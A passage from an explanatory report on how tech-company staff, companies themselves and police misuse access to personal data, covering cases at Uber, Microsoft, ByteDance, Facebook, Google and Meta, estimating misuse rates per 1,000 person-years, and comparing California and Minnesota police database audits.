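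The same logic applies to other totals. A rise in searches for a product may predict its maker's sales, and a rise in searches about symptoms may predict an outbreak. Removing names protects the users but doesn't make the totals less useful for prediction. Privacy reviews check whether data exposes anyone, so companies may guard totals less closely than personal records. AI providers have a similar problem, and OpenAI has dismissed an employee over prediction markets.

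It is unclear how closely Google guarded the rankings. The company says the tool was open to all employees. An FBI official spoke of Spagnuolo's "elevated access", and the complaint describes access to the rankings as restricted before release, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Perhaps everyone could open the tool but only some could see the unreleased lists. If Google is right, its whole workforce belongs in the denominator of a base rate. Either way, the tool carried a red "Google Confidential" banner, and Spagnuolo had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality policies.

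On 2 September 2026, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They argue that the wagers were ordinary bets outside US commodities law, and that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting from Zurich on a foreign platform. They also say the rankings had no commercial value to Google, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Wired noted that he did not outright deny profiting from internal information. Google put him on leave. The CFTC has also sued him, seeking repayment, penalties and a trading ban. The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026.

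The motion could succeed even if he used the data. A count of misuse should depend more on what he did than on whether betting on search rankings is commodities fraud. He invaded nobody's privacy, so a forecast of how often staff will read private conversations should leave him out, but a forecast of how often they will profit from what users type should include him if the allegations are true.

### Skill, harm and discovery

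None of these schemes required password cracking like Ruiz's at Yahoo. Abouammo typed usernames into a search box, the Coinbase workers copied records they could already open, and the Meta workers used a recovery tool as designed. Spagnuolo, if the allegations are true, needed only a login and a betting account, although hiding the winnings took more effort. Prosecutors accuse him of moving them through cryptocurrency privacy services, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*. Permission to open data is therefore a much better guide to who might sell it than technical skill.

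The number of people affected is a poor measure of how badly each was harmed. The evidence against Abouammo concerned only two accounts, but their owners risked prison. Alzabarah allegedly opened thousands, most of which may have been of no interest to the Saudi government. At Coinbase, customers whose records a bribed worker could access were at risk of theft. Spagnuolo's alleged victims were the traders on the other side of his bets, who lost money even though none of their data was exposed.

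In three of the four cases, events outside the company did much to expose the scheme. Someone warned Twitter about Alzabarah, and the ransom demand revealed the scale of the Coinbase campaign. *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that people were already asking in December 2025 whether the Polymarket account that had won more than $1 million belonged to a Google insider. Meta seems to be the exception, since it found its cases through an internal investigation.

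Thieves and gamblers tend to expose the insiders who supply them because they have to use the data to make money, and customers or other traders notice. A government that learns who runs an anonymous account can arrest the person without explaining how it found them. Companies and the public therefore probably miss insiders who work for governments more often than other insiders.

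## When did companies themselves track people through user data?

In the cases so far, workers broke their employer's rules, at least officially. Managers and security teams have also searched user data on the company's behalf, usually to find out who was leaking information or to protect staff. Approval rules and access logs offer much less protection against these searches.

### Uber's God View

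In 2011, Uber reportedly showed guests at its Chicago launch party God View, an internal map that tracked a city's cars and the customers who had ordered them in real time (Wehner, *Back in 2011, Uber allegedly showed off user location for fun*). The guests could watch about 30 people moving around New York. One guest, Julia Allison, recognised the entrepreneur Peter Sims on the map and texted him to say she knew where he was. According to the UIC Review of Intellectual Property Law, Sims stopped using Uber but did not complain publicly at the time, and the story spread only in 2014. A rule against employees snooping would not have prevented this, because Uber itself was displaying its riders' locations.

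In November 2014, BuzzFeed reporter Johana Bhuiyan took an Uber to the company's New York office to interview Josh Mohrer, who ran its business in the city. When she arrived, he told her, "I was tracking you." Gibson's *Uber investigating top executive over privacy violations* (2014) reports that he had not asked her permission. At about the same time, another Uber executive suggested that the company look into the personal lives of journalists who criticised it. There is no public evidence that anyone told Mohrer to track Bhuiyan, but he was open about it with her, so he probably didn't expect to get into trouble. Uber later disciplined him. A Lyft executive had also looked up a journalist's ride data, according to Fortune (2016).

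Uber responded to the outcry by announcing that data security specialists were continuously monitoring staff access. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, disputed this in a case, *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, that it announced in August 2017 and revised in 2018. The FTC alleged that Uber built an automated monitoring system in December 2014 but did not design or staff it to cover its thousands of workers. Uber stopped using the system in about August 2015 and began developing another. From then until May 2016, the FTC alleged, Uber was slow to follow up on alerts. For roughly the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of certain high-profile insiders, such as its own executives, and relied on staff to report colleagues who looked up anyone else. Uber settled, so no court tested these allegations.

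New York's Attorney General was also investigating Uber during those months. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* that closed the inquiry records Uber's assurances that it had removed riders' identities from the aerial map, limited staff access and begun auditing that access. Uber's lawyer signed it on 28 December 2015. If the FTC's dates are right, Uber was then monitoring little beyond its executives' accounts. Its claim to have begun auditing may have been literally true, but New York relied partly on what Uber told it.

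Uber paid New York $20,000 in a settlement. The only violation the Attorney General found was Uber's delay in reporting a data breach that exposed drivers' licence numbers, though press reports called the agreement the God View settlement. The agreement also required Uber to limit access to location data to designated employees through technical controls and a formal approval process.

Ward Spangenberg, a forensic investigator who joined Uber in March 2015 and worked there for 11 months, swore in a court declaration that weak security let staff track politicians, celebrities, former partners and former spouses. He told reporters that staff had searched for Beyoncé's trips, according to Reveal's *Uber said it protects you from spying. Security sources say otherwise* (2016). By his account, few employees took the on-screen warnings seriously, and Uber flagged searches of data on customers it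 labelled "MVPs" but not on ordinary riders. Uber had also renamed God View "Heaven View".

Spangenberg was suing Uber for age discrimination and retaliation, so he had a motive to make the company look bad, and Uber denied his claims. But Michael Sierchio, a former senior security engineer, also said that staff could look up anyone's ride without approval. The MVP detail resembles what the FTC later alleged about executives' accounts. The two men are probably right that the controls were weak, but their evidence doesn't show how many employees misused their access.

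In a memo published in Roberts and Kokalitcheva's *Uber Security Head Warns Staff After Latest Tracking Controversy* (2016), Uber's information security chief, John Flynn, told staff it was "absolutely untrue" that nearly all of them could see customer data. He wrote that Uber logged all access and that some requests needed approval from managers and the legal team. He also stressed improvements over the previous year, so he and Spangenberg may have been describing different periods. Uber's rules were broad in any case. Consumerist's *Security As An Afterthought* (2016) pointed out that the "legitimate business purpose" justifying a lookup could be anything from settling a dispute to fixing a bug.

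### Hunting for leaks

In 2012, Microsoft searched the Hotmail account of an anonymous French blogger. That September, it had received a tip that the blogger had source code from its product activation system. The blogger had used Hotmail, which Microsoft owned, to write to the tipster. Microsoft's legal compliance office approved the search, and what investigators found led to the arrest of Alex Kibkalo, a former employee accused of passing on the code. The search became public in 2014.

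John Frank, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, argued that the blogger had a history of selling stolen Microsoft code and that a legal team separate from the investigators had reviewed the evidence. Microsoft couldn't ask a judge for permission, he wrote, because courts do not issue orders allowing people to search themselves. He promised that a former federal judge would review the evidence before any future search, and that Microsoft would publish the number of searches and affected accounts. *Microsoft clarifies/revises procedures for searching Hotmail accounts* (2014), a post by the privacy blogger Dissent, includes Frank's statement.

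The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2014) replied that Microsoft had searched a customer's correspondence, not itself. EFF argued that Microsoft could have passed the tip to the FBI, which could have asked a court for a warrant, and that a reviewer paid by Microsoft, however well qualified, was no substitute for a neutral judge. It also noted that Microsoft's terms let the company open accounts to enforce a code of conduct so broad that it banned links to cartoon nudity.

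This seems the stronger argument, because even if Microsoft's lawyers may have judged the evidence fairly, the company was both the alleged victim and the one deciding whether to search. Within about a week, Microsoft said it would no longer inspect customers' private content when it suspected someone of trafficking in property stolen from the company, and would refer such cases to the police. It also promised to write this into its terms of service, which would make it binding. The promise covers theft, so it may not protect an employee who tells a reporter about a safety problem without handing over any documents. According to EFF (2014), Google's general counsel denied at the time that the company had searched a journalist's Gmail to find a leaker, but said its terms might legally permit such a search.

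ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, tried to identify journalists' sources. In October 2022 Forbes reported that ByteDance planned to use TikTok to track the locations of particular US citizens. TikTok criticized the story and said it would fire anyone who used its audit system that way. After an investigation by its lawyers and an outside law firm, ByteDance admitted in December that members of its internal audit team had opened the data of two journalists and a small number of people connected to them that summer, according to The Verge's *TikTok's parent company accessed the data of US journalists* (2022).

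The team was looking for whoever had leaked documents and recordings of internal meetings. It compared the journalists' IP addresses with the locations of employees it suspected. If a reporter and an employee had both connected from the same café, for example, they might have met there. An IP address gives only an approximate location, though, and the team failed to identify any sources. ByteDance said the team had tracked a former BuzzFeed reporter and a Financial Times reporter. Forbes counted three former BuzzFeed reporters, all of whom had since joined Forbes, so ByteDance's count may be too low.

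Four ByteDance employees lost their jobs. *ByteDance inquiry finds employees obtained data of U.S. TikTok users* (The New York Times, 2022) reported that the company fired all four, while *TikTok's latest data privacy blunder will 'significantly' undermine public trust* (Wagner, 2022) reported that one resigned and three were fired. They included Song Ye, the head of audit and risk control, who had reported directly to ByteDance's chief executive.

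TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, blamed the "poorly conceived acts of a few people". He may be right, since there is no public evidence that he or ByteDance's chief executive knew about the plan. But the people involved were working on an official leak inquiry in the department that investigated misconduct, so it is hard to see them as the same kind of snoopers as employees who look up a former girlfriend.

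### Locating people who made threats

Facebook tracked people for a better reason, to identify threats to the company. Its security staff kept a "be on lookout" list of people who had made threatening statements. In 2019 the US broadcaster CNBC reported, based on interviews with more than a dozen former security employees, that the company could use location data from its apps and websites to track people whose threats it considered credible. Some of the former employees questioned the ethics of the practice, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facebook spies on users to try to identify threats to the firm*.

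Facebook said any suggestion that the team had overstepped was "absolutely false". It said it had strict processes to protect privacy and referred threats to the police when necessary. It also said it used publicly available data and standard industry practices to work out how close a person was to its staff or offices. Facebook did not make clear whether it also used private location data from its own apps, as CNBC reported.

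If someone threatens to attack an office, the company has good reason to find out quickly whether that person is nearby, but it can be hard to decide who counts as a threat. The list held hundreds of people, and Naked Security's *Facebook tracks users it thinks may harm its employees* reported that some were on it after losing a contract or being fired. Facebook was judging people who had quarrelled with it, and they had no obvious way to learn that they were on the list or to challenge their inclusion.

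### Counting orders as well as snoopers

Defining misuse as access for a purpose the job does not require works poorly when the company itself directs the tracking. If a manager asks an investigator to check a journalist's location, the investigator's job does, in a narrow sense, require it. A better test is whether running the service or keeping people safe requires the lookup. By that standard, the party display and the search for journalists' sources were misuse, but locating someone who had made a credible death threat was not. The Hotmail search is harder to classify because Microsoft had evidence of a crime but could have taken it to the police.

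Company-directed tracking is also more sensibly measured by the number of decisions to track people per company per year. Four people lost their jobs over ByteDance's plan, but counting them as four cases would treat one plan as four independent acts of misconduct. Dismissals are a poor guide because Microsoft and Facebook regarded their searches as legitimate and had no reason to fire anyone over them.

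### Why ordinary controls fail

Suppose an investigator in a leak inquiry wants to open a reporter's account. The access tool requires a reason, so the investigator enters the inquiry's case number. A second employee approves the request because the inquiry is official. An auditor later finds a valid case number and an approval in the log. Each control worked as designed, but none prevented the company from tracking the reporter.

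Controls can be even weaker when the company itself tracks people. ByteDance's own auditors did the tracking, Microsoft's legal compliance office approved the search, and Uber decided whose accounts to monitor. A junior employee who objects has to challenge a superior, often without knowing the full reason for the request.

Outsiders learned of these cases because Mohrer told Bhuiyan himself, the Hotmail search appeared in court papers, and former employees talked to CNBC and Reveal. ByteDance investigated only after Forbes published its story. Leak hunting is therefore especially worrying, because if it frightens employees out of talking to reporters, the public loses one of the main ways it learns about such tracking.

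### Which checks could bind managers

An outside review helps only if managers can't ignore it. In November 2014, Uber hired the law firm Hogan Lovells to examine its privacy practices, and it received the firm's recommendations in January 2015. By about August it had stopped using its monitoring system. ByteDance hired an outside law firm only after a news report. The firm established that the tracking had happened, but the public knows its findings mainly through ByteDance's own memos.

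Under its settlement with the FTC, Uber must obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years and send it to the FTC. It must also not misrepresent how it monitors staff access to user data. This second requirement covers only false claims, so it would do little against a company that had never promised to monitor that access.

Privacy groups thought the order was too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the FTC to make Uber use automated monitoring for abuse of location data. According to the law firm Mintz (2018), EPIC and the World Privacy Forum also wanted the FTC to publish the assessments automatically, but the FTC refused, saying that people could request them under freedom of information law. Two commissioners sided with the critics. Publication would let riders see whether Uber had quietly dropped its monitoring again.

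Regulatory orders can also help employees resist their managers. Twitter was already under an FTC order on privacy and security when the agency investigated reports that outsiders had received unrestricted access to its data and systems. In 2024, the FTC told Congress that Elon Musk, then the new chief executive, had directed staff to do things that would have broken the order. According to the campaign group Check My Ads, long-serving security employees intervened and added safeguards. The order gave them a legal reason to resist, though it might not have worked if they had already left.

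Microsoft's second policy leaves the decision to search to the police and, where the law requires a warrant, a judge. Putting a separate team in charge of the data is a weaker version of the same idea. ByteDance said its US data security team had already taken control of some American users' information, which limited what the auditors could reach. However, that team still belonged to the same corporate group. Technical limits that prevent the company from reading the content would apply to managers and staff alike.

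Notifying users would alert the people best placed to object. Bhuiyan learned that Mohrer was tracking her only because he mentioned it. Immediate notice would ruin a genuine theft inquiry, so a company might have to delay it by a few months. The company would also send the notices itself, so it could leave out the searches it most wanted to hide. A regulator would therefore need to make notice compulsory and have an outside assessor compare the notices with the access log.

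## How many tech employees are caught?

Most of the misuse described so far became public because a victim, a colleague or a reporter found out, so the public cases alone can't give a rate. Calculating one requires a company's own count of the people it caught, along with the number who had the same opportunity. Figures close to this exist for only two companies, Facebook and Google, and neither chose to publish them. Facebook's appeared in a book, and Google's leaked to a reporter.

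### Facebook's 52 dismissals

Between January 2014 and August 2015, Facebook fired 52 people for abusing their access to user data, according to *An Ugly Truth* (2021), a book by the New York Times reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang. Almost all of them were men looking up women they were interested in.

One Facebook engineer opened a woman's profile on the internal systems at 10 p.m. at the company's headquarters. He could see information including her politics, her interests and her real-time location, according to MIT Technology Review's book review *Why Facebook can never fix itself* (2021). Engineers could also read private messages and view photos that users had deleted, according to Fox Business' *Facebook reportedly fired 52 employees who were caught spying on users*.

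Most of the men only looked at the data, but a few acted on what they found. One had a fight with a woman while they were on holiday together in Europe, and she left to be alone. He used Facebook's data to find her new hotel and confronted her there. Another learned that a woman he liked often went to Dolores Park in San Francisco, so he went there and found her with her friends.

According to the book, these men looked up particular accounts on their work laptops, and the unusual activity set off alerts that reached their managers. In publicly known cases, people usually noticed the misuse before software did. But the 52 dismissals at Facebook suggest that software catches many snoopers whose firings never reach the news.

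### What Stamos told Zuckerberg

In September 2015, Alex Stamos, who had become Facebook's security chief that summer, presented the dismissals to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives and told them that engineers had been misusing user data almost every month. He warned that the 52 dismissed employees were only the ones Facebook had caught and that hundreds more might have gone unnoticed.

Zuckerberg was upset and asked why nobody had thought to tighten engineers' access. Frenkel and Kang point out that he had designed the system himself to let engineers build things without waiting for permission, and had refused to change it as the company grew.

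When Stamos gave his presentation, 16,744 people could open users' private data. He wanted to cut that to fewer than 5,000, and to fewer than 100 for the most sensitive data, such as locations and passwords.

Facebook was dismissing about 31 people a year. If misuse were spread evenly among those with access, limiting access to 5,000 people would reduce this to about 9 cases a year, and limiting it to 100 would reduce it to about one every five years. The real reduction could be smaller, because people determined to snoop might ask to keep their access. It could be larger if the people who lost access had the least work to do with the data and so the most idle curiosity.

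It isn't clear how much of this Facebook carried out. In 2018, two and a half years after the presentation, a Facebook employee told the Guardian, "You are trusted with a lot of stuff you don't need access to," a remark that Cox repeats. In 2021 a spokesperson told Fox Business that since 2015 the company had strengthened its training and its systems for detecting and preventing abuse, and was reducing engineers' need to open some types of data. The spokesperson gave no new figure for how many people had access.

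A security failure revealed in 2019 also suggests that access stayed wide. Applications built by Facebook employees recorded users' passwords in readable form on internal servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2019), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that the archives went back to 2012 and may have held the passwords of 200 million to 600 million users, and that more than 20,000 employees could search them. Stamos had wanted fewer than 100 people to have that kind of data. But Facebook hadn't meant to give anyone these passwords, so the 20,000 figure doesn't show that it had rejected his proposal.

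About 2,000 engineers or developers had made some nine million queries for data that included the passwords, according to MacRumors (2019). Most were probably looking for something else in the same records. Facebook said it had found no evidence to date that anyone inside the company had abused the passwords. But it could have missed abuse, because someone who copied a password could have logged in from home like any other user, without making a suspicious lookup on a work laptop. The 52 dismissals could include such a person only if Facebook found out some other way.

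### The Facebook rate

Twenty months is 1.67 years, so the calculation is:

16,744 people × 1.67 years ≈ 27,900 person-years

52 cases ÷ 27,900 person-years ≈ 1.9 cases per 1,000 person-years

Facebook caught and fired roughly one in every 540 people with access each year. With 52 cases, chance affects this rate much less than it did for the invented company with 4. If the cases were independent, the long-run rate would lie between about 1.4 and 2.4 per 1,000 people a year. The larger uncertainty is in the 16,744 figure.

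That number seems to come only from the book, and it is too high to count only Facebook employees. Facebook reported 23,165 employees at the end of September 2017, 47% more than a year earlier, which implies about 15,800 in September 2016. Stamos gave his presentation a year before that, when the company was smaller. If Facebook had grown at the same pace in the previous year, it would have had about 10,700 employees in September 2015. About 6,000 of the people with access would therefore have worked for someone else.

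Contractors are the most likely explanation. According to MIT Technology Review, everyone who worked at Facebook had access, whatever their job or seniority. In 2018, a former contractor showed Cox that he could see who ran any Facebook page, which is not public. The figure might also count login accounts, some of them duplicates, instead of people.

Press reports call the 52 "employees". If Stamos counted only employees who lost their jobs, but his access figure included contractors, the calculation divides a count of employees by a count of employees and contractors.

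The calculation also assumes that all 16,744 people had access for the full 20 months, but that was the number at the end, and Facebook was growing fast. If access had grown by 47% a year, the average would have been about 12,400 people and the rate about 2.5 per 1,000 person-years. Counting only the estimated employees, with the same adjustment for growth, raises the rate to about 4. So 1.9 is probably low even as a measure of the people Facebook caught.

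The count may also overstate how much misuse occurred in that period. A company that starts looking harder for employees who misuse user data will find some who have done so for years, so its first count includes a backlog. If some of the 52 had begun before 2014, a later period with the same amount of misuse would have fewer dismissals.

Stamos's warning allows a rough estimate of the detection rate. "Hundreds" should mean that Facebook missed at least 200 people, so the 52 it caught would be at most 52 ÷ 252, or about 21%, of the total. At 21%, the corrected rate would be about 9 per 1,000 person-years. If Facebook had missed 500 people, the detection rate would be about 9% and the corrected rate about 20 per 1,000.

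This is a security chief's judgement, and he was arguing for tighter controls, which gave him a reason to stress what Facebook might have missed. There is no sign that he had audited a random sample of lookups, which would support a real estimate. Still, he had seen the case files, and his guess fits what is known about how Facebook caught people, because alerts for unusual activity would tend to miss an engineer who looked up one person once.

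### Google's leaked figures

In 2021 Motherboard obtained an internal Google document on investigations into the company's staff. According to Vice, Google fired 36 employees in 2020 for security-related reasons. The person who supplied the document said Google fired 26 in 2019 and 18 in 2018.

Most of these people may not have looked at anyone's private data. In 2020, 86% of security allegations against employees included mishandling confidential information, such as passing internal material to outsiders. Another 10% concerned misuse of systems, down from 13% in 2019. That category covers opening user or employee data against Google's policies, helping others do so, and changing or deleting such data.

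Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 135,301 employees at the end of 2020, so the rate for all security matters was:

36 cases ÷ 135,301 person-years ≈ 0.27 per 1,000 person-years

The calculation for 2019, with 26 dismissals and 118,899 employees, gives about 0.22. Dismissals therefore rose faster than the workforce did.

Estimating the dismissal rate for misuse of systems requires assuming that misuse makes up the same share of dismissals as of allegations, which is 10%. That gives 3.6 dismissals, or about 0.03 per 1,000 person-years. The same assumption gives 3.4 dismissals for 2019 (13% of 26), so the estimate is similar in both years, but one or two more dismissals would change it a lot.

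The assumption could easily be wrong. If Google fires people for reading a stranger's email but only warns those who forward an internal memo, misuse of systems would make up more than 10% of dismissals. A Google spokesperson told Motherboard that the cases "mostly" involved "proprietary and sensitive corporate information or IP", which sets a rough upper limit on that share. If "mostly" means more than half of the dismissals, Google fired fewer than 18 people over user data in 2020, a rate below 0.13 per 1,000.

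Corporate information is also a broad category. In November 2019 Google fired four employees for what it called violations of its data-security policies (De Vynck, Bergen and Gallagher, 2019). The firings came during a conflict between management and activist workers. The four may well be among that year's 26 security dismissals, in which case they make up 15% of the total. Whether or not Google was right to fire them, their dismissals aren't evidence of how often its staff snoop on users.

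### Why the two rates are so far apart

| | Facebook | Google, all security matters | Google, misuse of systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2014 to August 2015 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Dismissals | 52 | 36 | 3.6 (assumes 10% of 36) |
| People in the calculation | 16,744 with access to user data | 135,301 employees of Alphabet | 135,301 employees of Alphabet |
| Person-years | about 27,900 | about 135,300 | about 135,300 |
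| Dismissals per 1,000 person-years | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Facebook's rate is about seventy times Google's rate for misuse of systems, or about fourteen times if Google's upper limit of 0.13 is used. The comparison does not show that Facebook's staff were seventy times more likely to snoop.

Much of the gap could come from the denominator. Almost everyone at Facebook seems to have had access, so dividing by the whole workforce gives about the same rate as dividing by people with access. Google's 135,301 includes sales staff, lawyers and people at Alphabet's other businesses, many of whom could not open a user's account. Google says it limits access to "necessary individuals" but has not said how many there are. If there were 10,000, its rate for misuse of systems would be 0.36 per 1,000 person-years and the gap would shrink to about fivefold. The rates would be equal if about 1,900 people,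 or 1.4% of Alphabet's employees, had access. That may be too few for a company that runs email, maps, video and phone services for billions of people, but nobody outside Google can check how many have access.

The companies also counted different things. In 2021 Facebook said it had "fired every single employee ever found to be improperly accessing data". If that's true, its dismissals include everyone it caught. At Google, mishandling data can also lead to a warning, training or coaching, according to the leaked document, and workers who received only these are not among the 36. If Google dismissed only one in five of the people it found misusing its systems, it would have found 18 people in 2020, not 3.6, and the rate would be 0.13.

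Google's category of misuse was also wider than Facebook's because it included snooping on colleagues. That should make Google's rate higher, so it can't explain the gap. However, a worker who sold user data to an outsider might be counted under mishandling of confidential information instead of misuse of systems, and the 10% would then leave out some of the worst cases.

Differences in controls probably also explain part of the gap. Google says its staff must justify opening user data and go through several stages of review before they can open sensitive data. Facebook had alerts in 2014, but seems to have left access open to nearly all employees. In 2015, a Finnish music producer visiting Facebook's Los Angeles campus watched an engineer open the producer's account without a password. A company that requires a justification before a lookup should have fewer snoopers than one that checks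 for them afterwards. Google's figures are also five or six years later than Facebook's, from a time when the industry was taking insider snooping more seriously.

The product may also affect the number of cases. Facebook organised its data around named people and their friends, so a worker curious about a date could type in the date's name. A Google account holds more private material in many ways, but an employee may need to know the person's email address first. This is a guess, though, and Barksdale had no trouble finding the accounts of four teenagers he knew.

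Finally, each company was looking for something different. Facebook's number comes from cases of user data abuse that a new security chief gathered to persuade executives that there was a problem. Google's document covered all security investigations, and the figures suggest that investigators spent most of their time on leaks, so they would tend to find leakers. A low count of dismissals for snooping could therefore mean that few employees snooped or that few investigators were looking for snoopers.

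Facebook's figure is much closer to a proper base rate than Google's, because it counts misuse of user data and divides by the number of people with access. Google's figure is useful mainly as a sign that a large company with stricter controls may catch far fewer people. It isn't an upper limit on misuse, because dividing by the true number of people with access could raise it tenfold or more.

### Cases that dismissal counts miss

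Counts of dismissals leave out people who quit before the company can fire them. Alzabarah resigned from Twitter, and Abouammo had left more than three years before FBI agents questioned him. A count of Twitter's dismissals for misuse in those years would omit both men, though theirs is the most serious case of its kind on record. At ByteDance, by one account, one of the four people who lost their jobs over the tracking of journalists resigned.

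These counts can easily miss contractors too. A supplier's worker who misuses data may stop being assigned to the client, which then has no dismissal to record. The security team is another weak spot, as one of Cox's sources said of Facebook's. The counts also rarely include tracking ordered by the company itself.

Colleagues don't fill these gaps, because someone can work at a company for years and hear about only a small fraction of the cases. The former Facebook employee who told Cox in 2018 about three dismissals had missed most of them, since Facebook had by then fired at least 52 people in one 20-month period.

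The public hears even less. In September 2015, Facebook executives knew the number of dismissals and how many people had access. In 2018 the company would not tell Motherboard how many employees had such access, and the number of dismissals became public only in July 2021. Some companies may not even have a count. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Ring, the Amazon-owned maker of home security cameras, did not know how often its staff had misused customers' videos. Ring settled but disagreed with the allegations.

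### Counts since 2021

No large platform seems to have published its own count since 2021. The closest figure comes from a November 2022 Wall Street Journal report on Meta workers who took over users' accounts, sometimes for bribes. Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors for this over the previous year, according to TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts*. The figure came from internal documents and people familiar with the situation, not a Meta announcement.

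This number can't be turned into a rate because the Journal's report, as retold by TheWrap and in SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022), does not seem to include how many people could use the account-recovery tool. If there were 24 cases in a year, about 13,000 people would need to have had access for the rate to match Facebook's earlier 1.9 per 1,000. That is conceivable for a tool that security guards could use, but if far fewer people had access, the rate was much higher than in 2015.

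The Meta count covers only account takeovers, so it leaves out anyone the company caught reading messages or looking up former partners that year. It also combines people Meta fired with people it disciplined in other ways, although Facebook had said the year before that it fired everyone it found improperly accessing data. Perhaps the company treated some takeovers as less serious, such as when a worker helped a friend back into a locked account, or perhaps its policy was never as strict as the statement suggested.

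Companies could fill this gap fairly easily. Google told Motherboard that it already publicises "the number and outcome" of its investigations to its own employees. To be useful, a public version would also need to state how many people could open user data that year and how many received a warning instead of losing their jobs.

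## What do police, spy agencies and hospitals find when they check?

Some public bodies already publish the kind of misuse counts that tech companies keep private. Agencies that use California's police database network must tell the state each year how often they investigated misuse of it. In 2013 Minnesota's legislative auditor reviewed searches of the state's driver records by about 11,000 law enforcement users. Like a Facebook engineer in 2015, these workers can type in a name and read about someone who will probably never find out.

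### Minnesota's check of its search logs

Minnesota's Driver and Vehicle Services website gave police access to drivers' addresses, photos and other protected information. Officers looked up more than 1.4 million licence records in a year, and the state did little to monitor them, according to MPR News' *Auditor* (2013).

The auditors counted the misuse that agencies had already investigated. In fiscal year 2012 those investigations found that 88 law enforcement staff had misused the data, according to the Minnesota Legislative Audit Commission's *Minutes Evaluation Subcommittee* (2013).

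88 cases ÷ 11,000 person-years = 8 cases per 1,000 person-years

That is about four times Facebook's dismissal rate of 1.9. The Minnesota figure is broader because it includes people who kept their jobs and some who searched for work purposes that state law didn't allow.

The auditors also reviewed the website's audit trails, which record who searched for what and when. Over half of the users had made questionable searches, according to MPR News' *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016). They had looked up themselves or people with the same last name, or had searched disproportionately for one sex. The auditors couldn't tell how many of these searches were misuse, because ordinary police work can produce the same patterns. An officer named Johnson will stop many other Johnsons in Minnesota, and one who mostly patrols a men's prison road crew or a construction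 route will look up mostly men.

One of the auditors' examples is harder to explain innocently. In one month, 110 employees of 59 agencies searched for the same murder victim 158 times, and few murder investigations need that many agencies. If four in five of those employees were merely curious, 88 people snooped on that one victim, as many snoopers as the agencies' investigations had identified in the whole year.

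In 2016 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of many lawsuits by Minnesotans who had obtained records of hundreds of searches for their names, because the records did not show that the searches were unlawful. The state's public safety department asks the agency of the officer who ran a search to decide whether it was misuse.

Minnesota Legislative Auditor James Nobles told lawmakers that the audit trail supplied the evidence to dismiss and charge a natural resources employee. Prosecutors accused the employee of viewing the records of at least 5,000 people, mostly women. By April 2014 the state had started random audits and introduced a tool that looks for unusual patterns. *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases*, a report from Nobles's office, noted that the tool still needed better rules for spotting misuse.

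### California's yearly reports

The California Law Enforcement Telecommunications System (CLETS) gives police access to criminal histories and driver records. For 2024, all 1,691 subscribing agencies reported to the state, according to the California Department of Justice's *Summary of September 30, 2025 CLETS Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). They carried out 145 investigations, of which 55 found no misuse and 17 were still open. The rest found 74 violations, after which 15 people lost their jobs and 10 resigned.

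California had over 119,400 full-time law enforcement employees that year, according to PPIC, a research institute, so the rate was:

74 violations ÷ 119,400 person-years ≈ 0.6 per 1,000 person-years

The true rate could be higher, because some of those employees never use CLETS, or lower, because some CLETS users work outside the police, such as at a county human services agency. Counting only the 15 dismissals would cut the rate to about 0.13, a fifth of the rate for all violations.

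Enforcement matters more than the reporting rule itself. In February 2025, when 611 agencies had yet to report, California's 2024 total was 42 violations, according to the California Department of Justice's *Summary of April 8, 2025 CLETS Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Late reports and newly closed investigations raised it to 74. In 2017, only about 53% of agencies had filed, and the Los Angeles Police Department had failed to file for years. After pressure from EFF, the state threatened to cut off agencies that didn't comply, and 98% reported in 2018, according to EFF's *The California Attorney General's Office Says It's Finally Taking Database Abuse Seriously*.

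A single bad procedure can also account for most of the violations in a year. In 2023 agencies reported a record 7,275 violations, but 6,789 of them came from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which had used the databases to run background checks on concealed-gun permit applicants. CLETS rules forbid this, but it was a department practice, closer to company-ordered tracking than to snooping by individual employees. Job losses are a steadier measure. From 2019 to 2023, EFF counted 42 firings and 50 resignations, or about 18 a year, compared with 22 in 2017 and 25 in 2024.

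### What officers look up

The Associated Press tried to count cases nationally by requesting records from all 50 states and about three dozen large police departments. Between 2013 and 2015, officers and other staff who misused databases were fired, were suspended or resigned more than 325 times, according to its report *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases*. They received lesser discipline more than 250 times, and the records didn't specify the penalty in over 90 other cases.

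Those figures add up to at least 665 cases, or about 220 a year. That is certainly too low, because some states refused to answer or kept no usable records. Florida reported about 400 violations of its driver database in two years but did not say what the punishments were. California has about an eighth of the US population, so if its 74 violations in 2024 were typical, the national total would be nearly 600 a year.

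The motives resemble those in the tech cases. A Denver officer met a hospital employee during a sexual assault investigation, then searched for her phone number and called her at home. In Mancos, Colorado, a marshal whose girlfriend was seeing a man with a white pickup asked colleagues to check the plates of every white pickup they saw. A Miami-Dade officer admitted looking up celebrities, including the basketball player LeBron James. Others sought money, including a retired New York sergeant who had sold records to a private investigator.

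Agencies found some cases through audits, some while investigating other misconduct, and some because the target grew suspicious and complained. Carol Gibbs, who ran a database for the Illinois State Police, said that if officers made 10,000 queries in a month, her staff couldn't know that any were improper unless someone complained. Automatic blocks are also hard to design, because an officer's search for his former wife's new boyfriend could be legitimate if the boyfriend is a suspect.

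### Border and immigration staff

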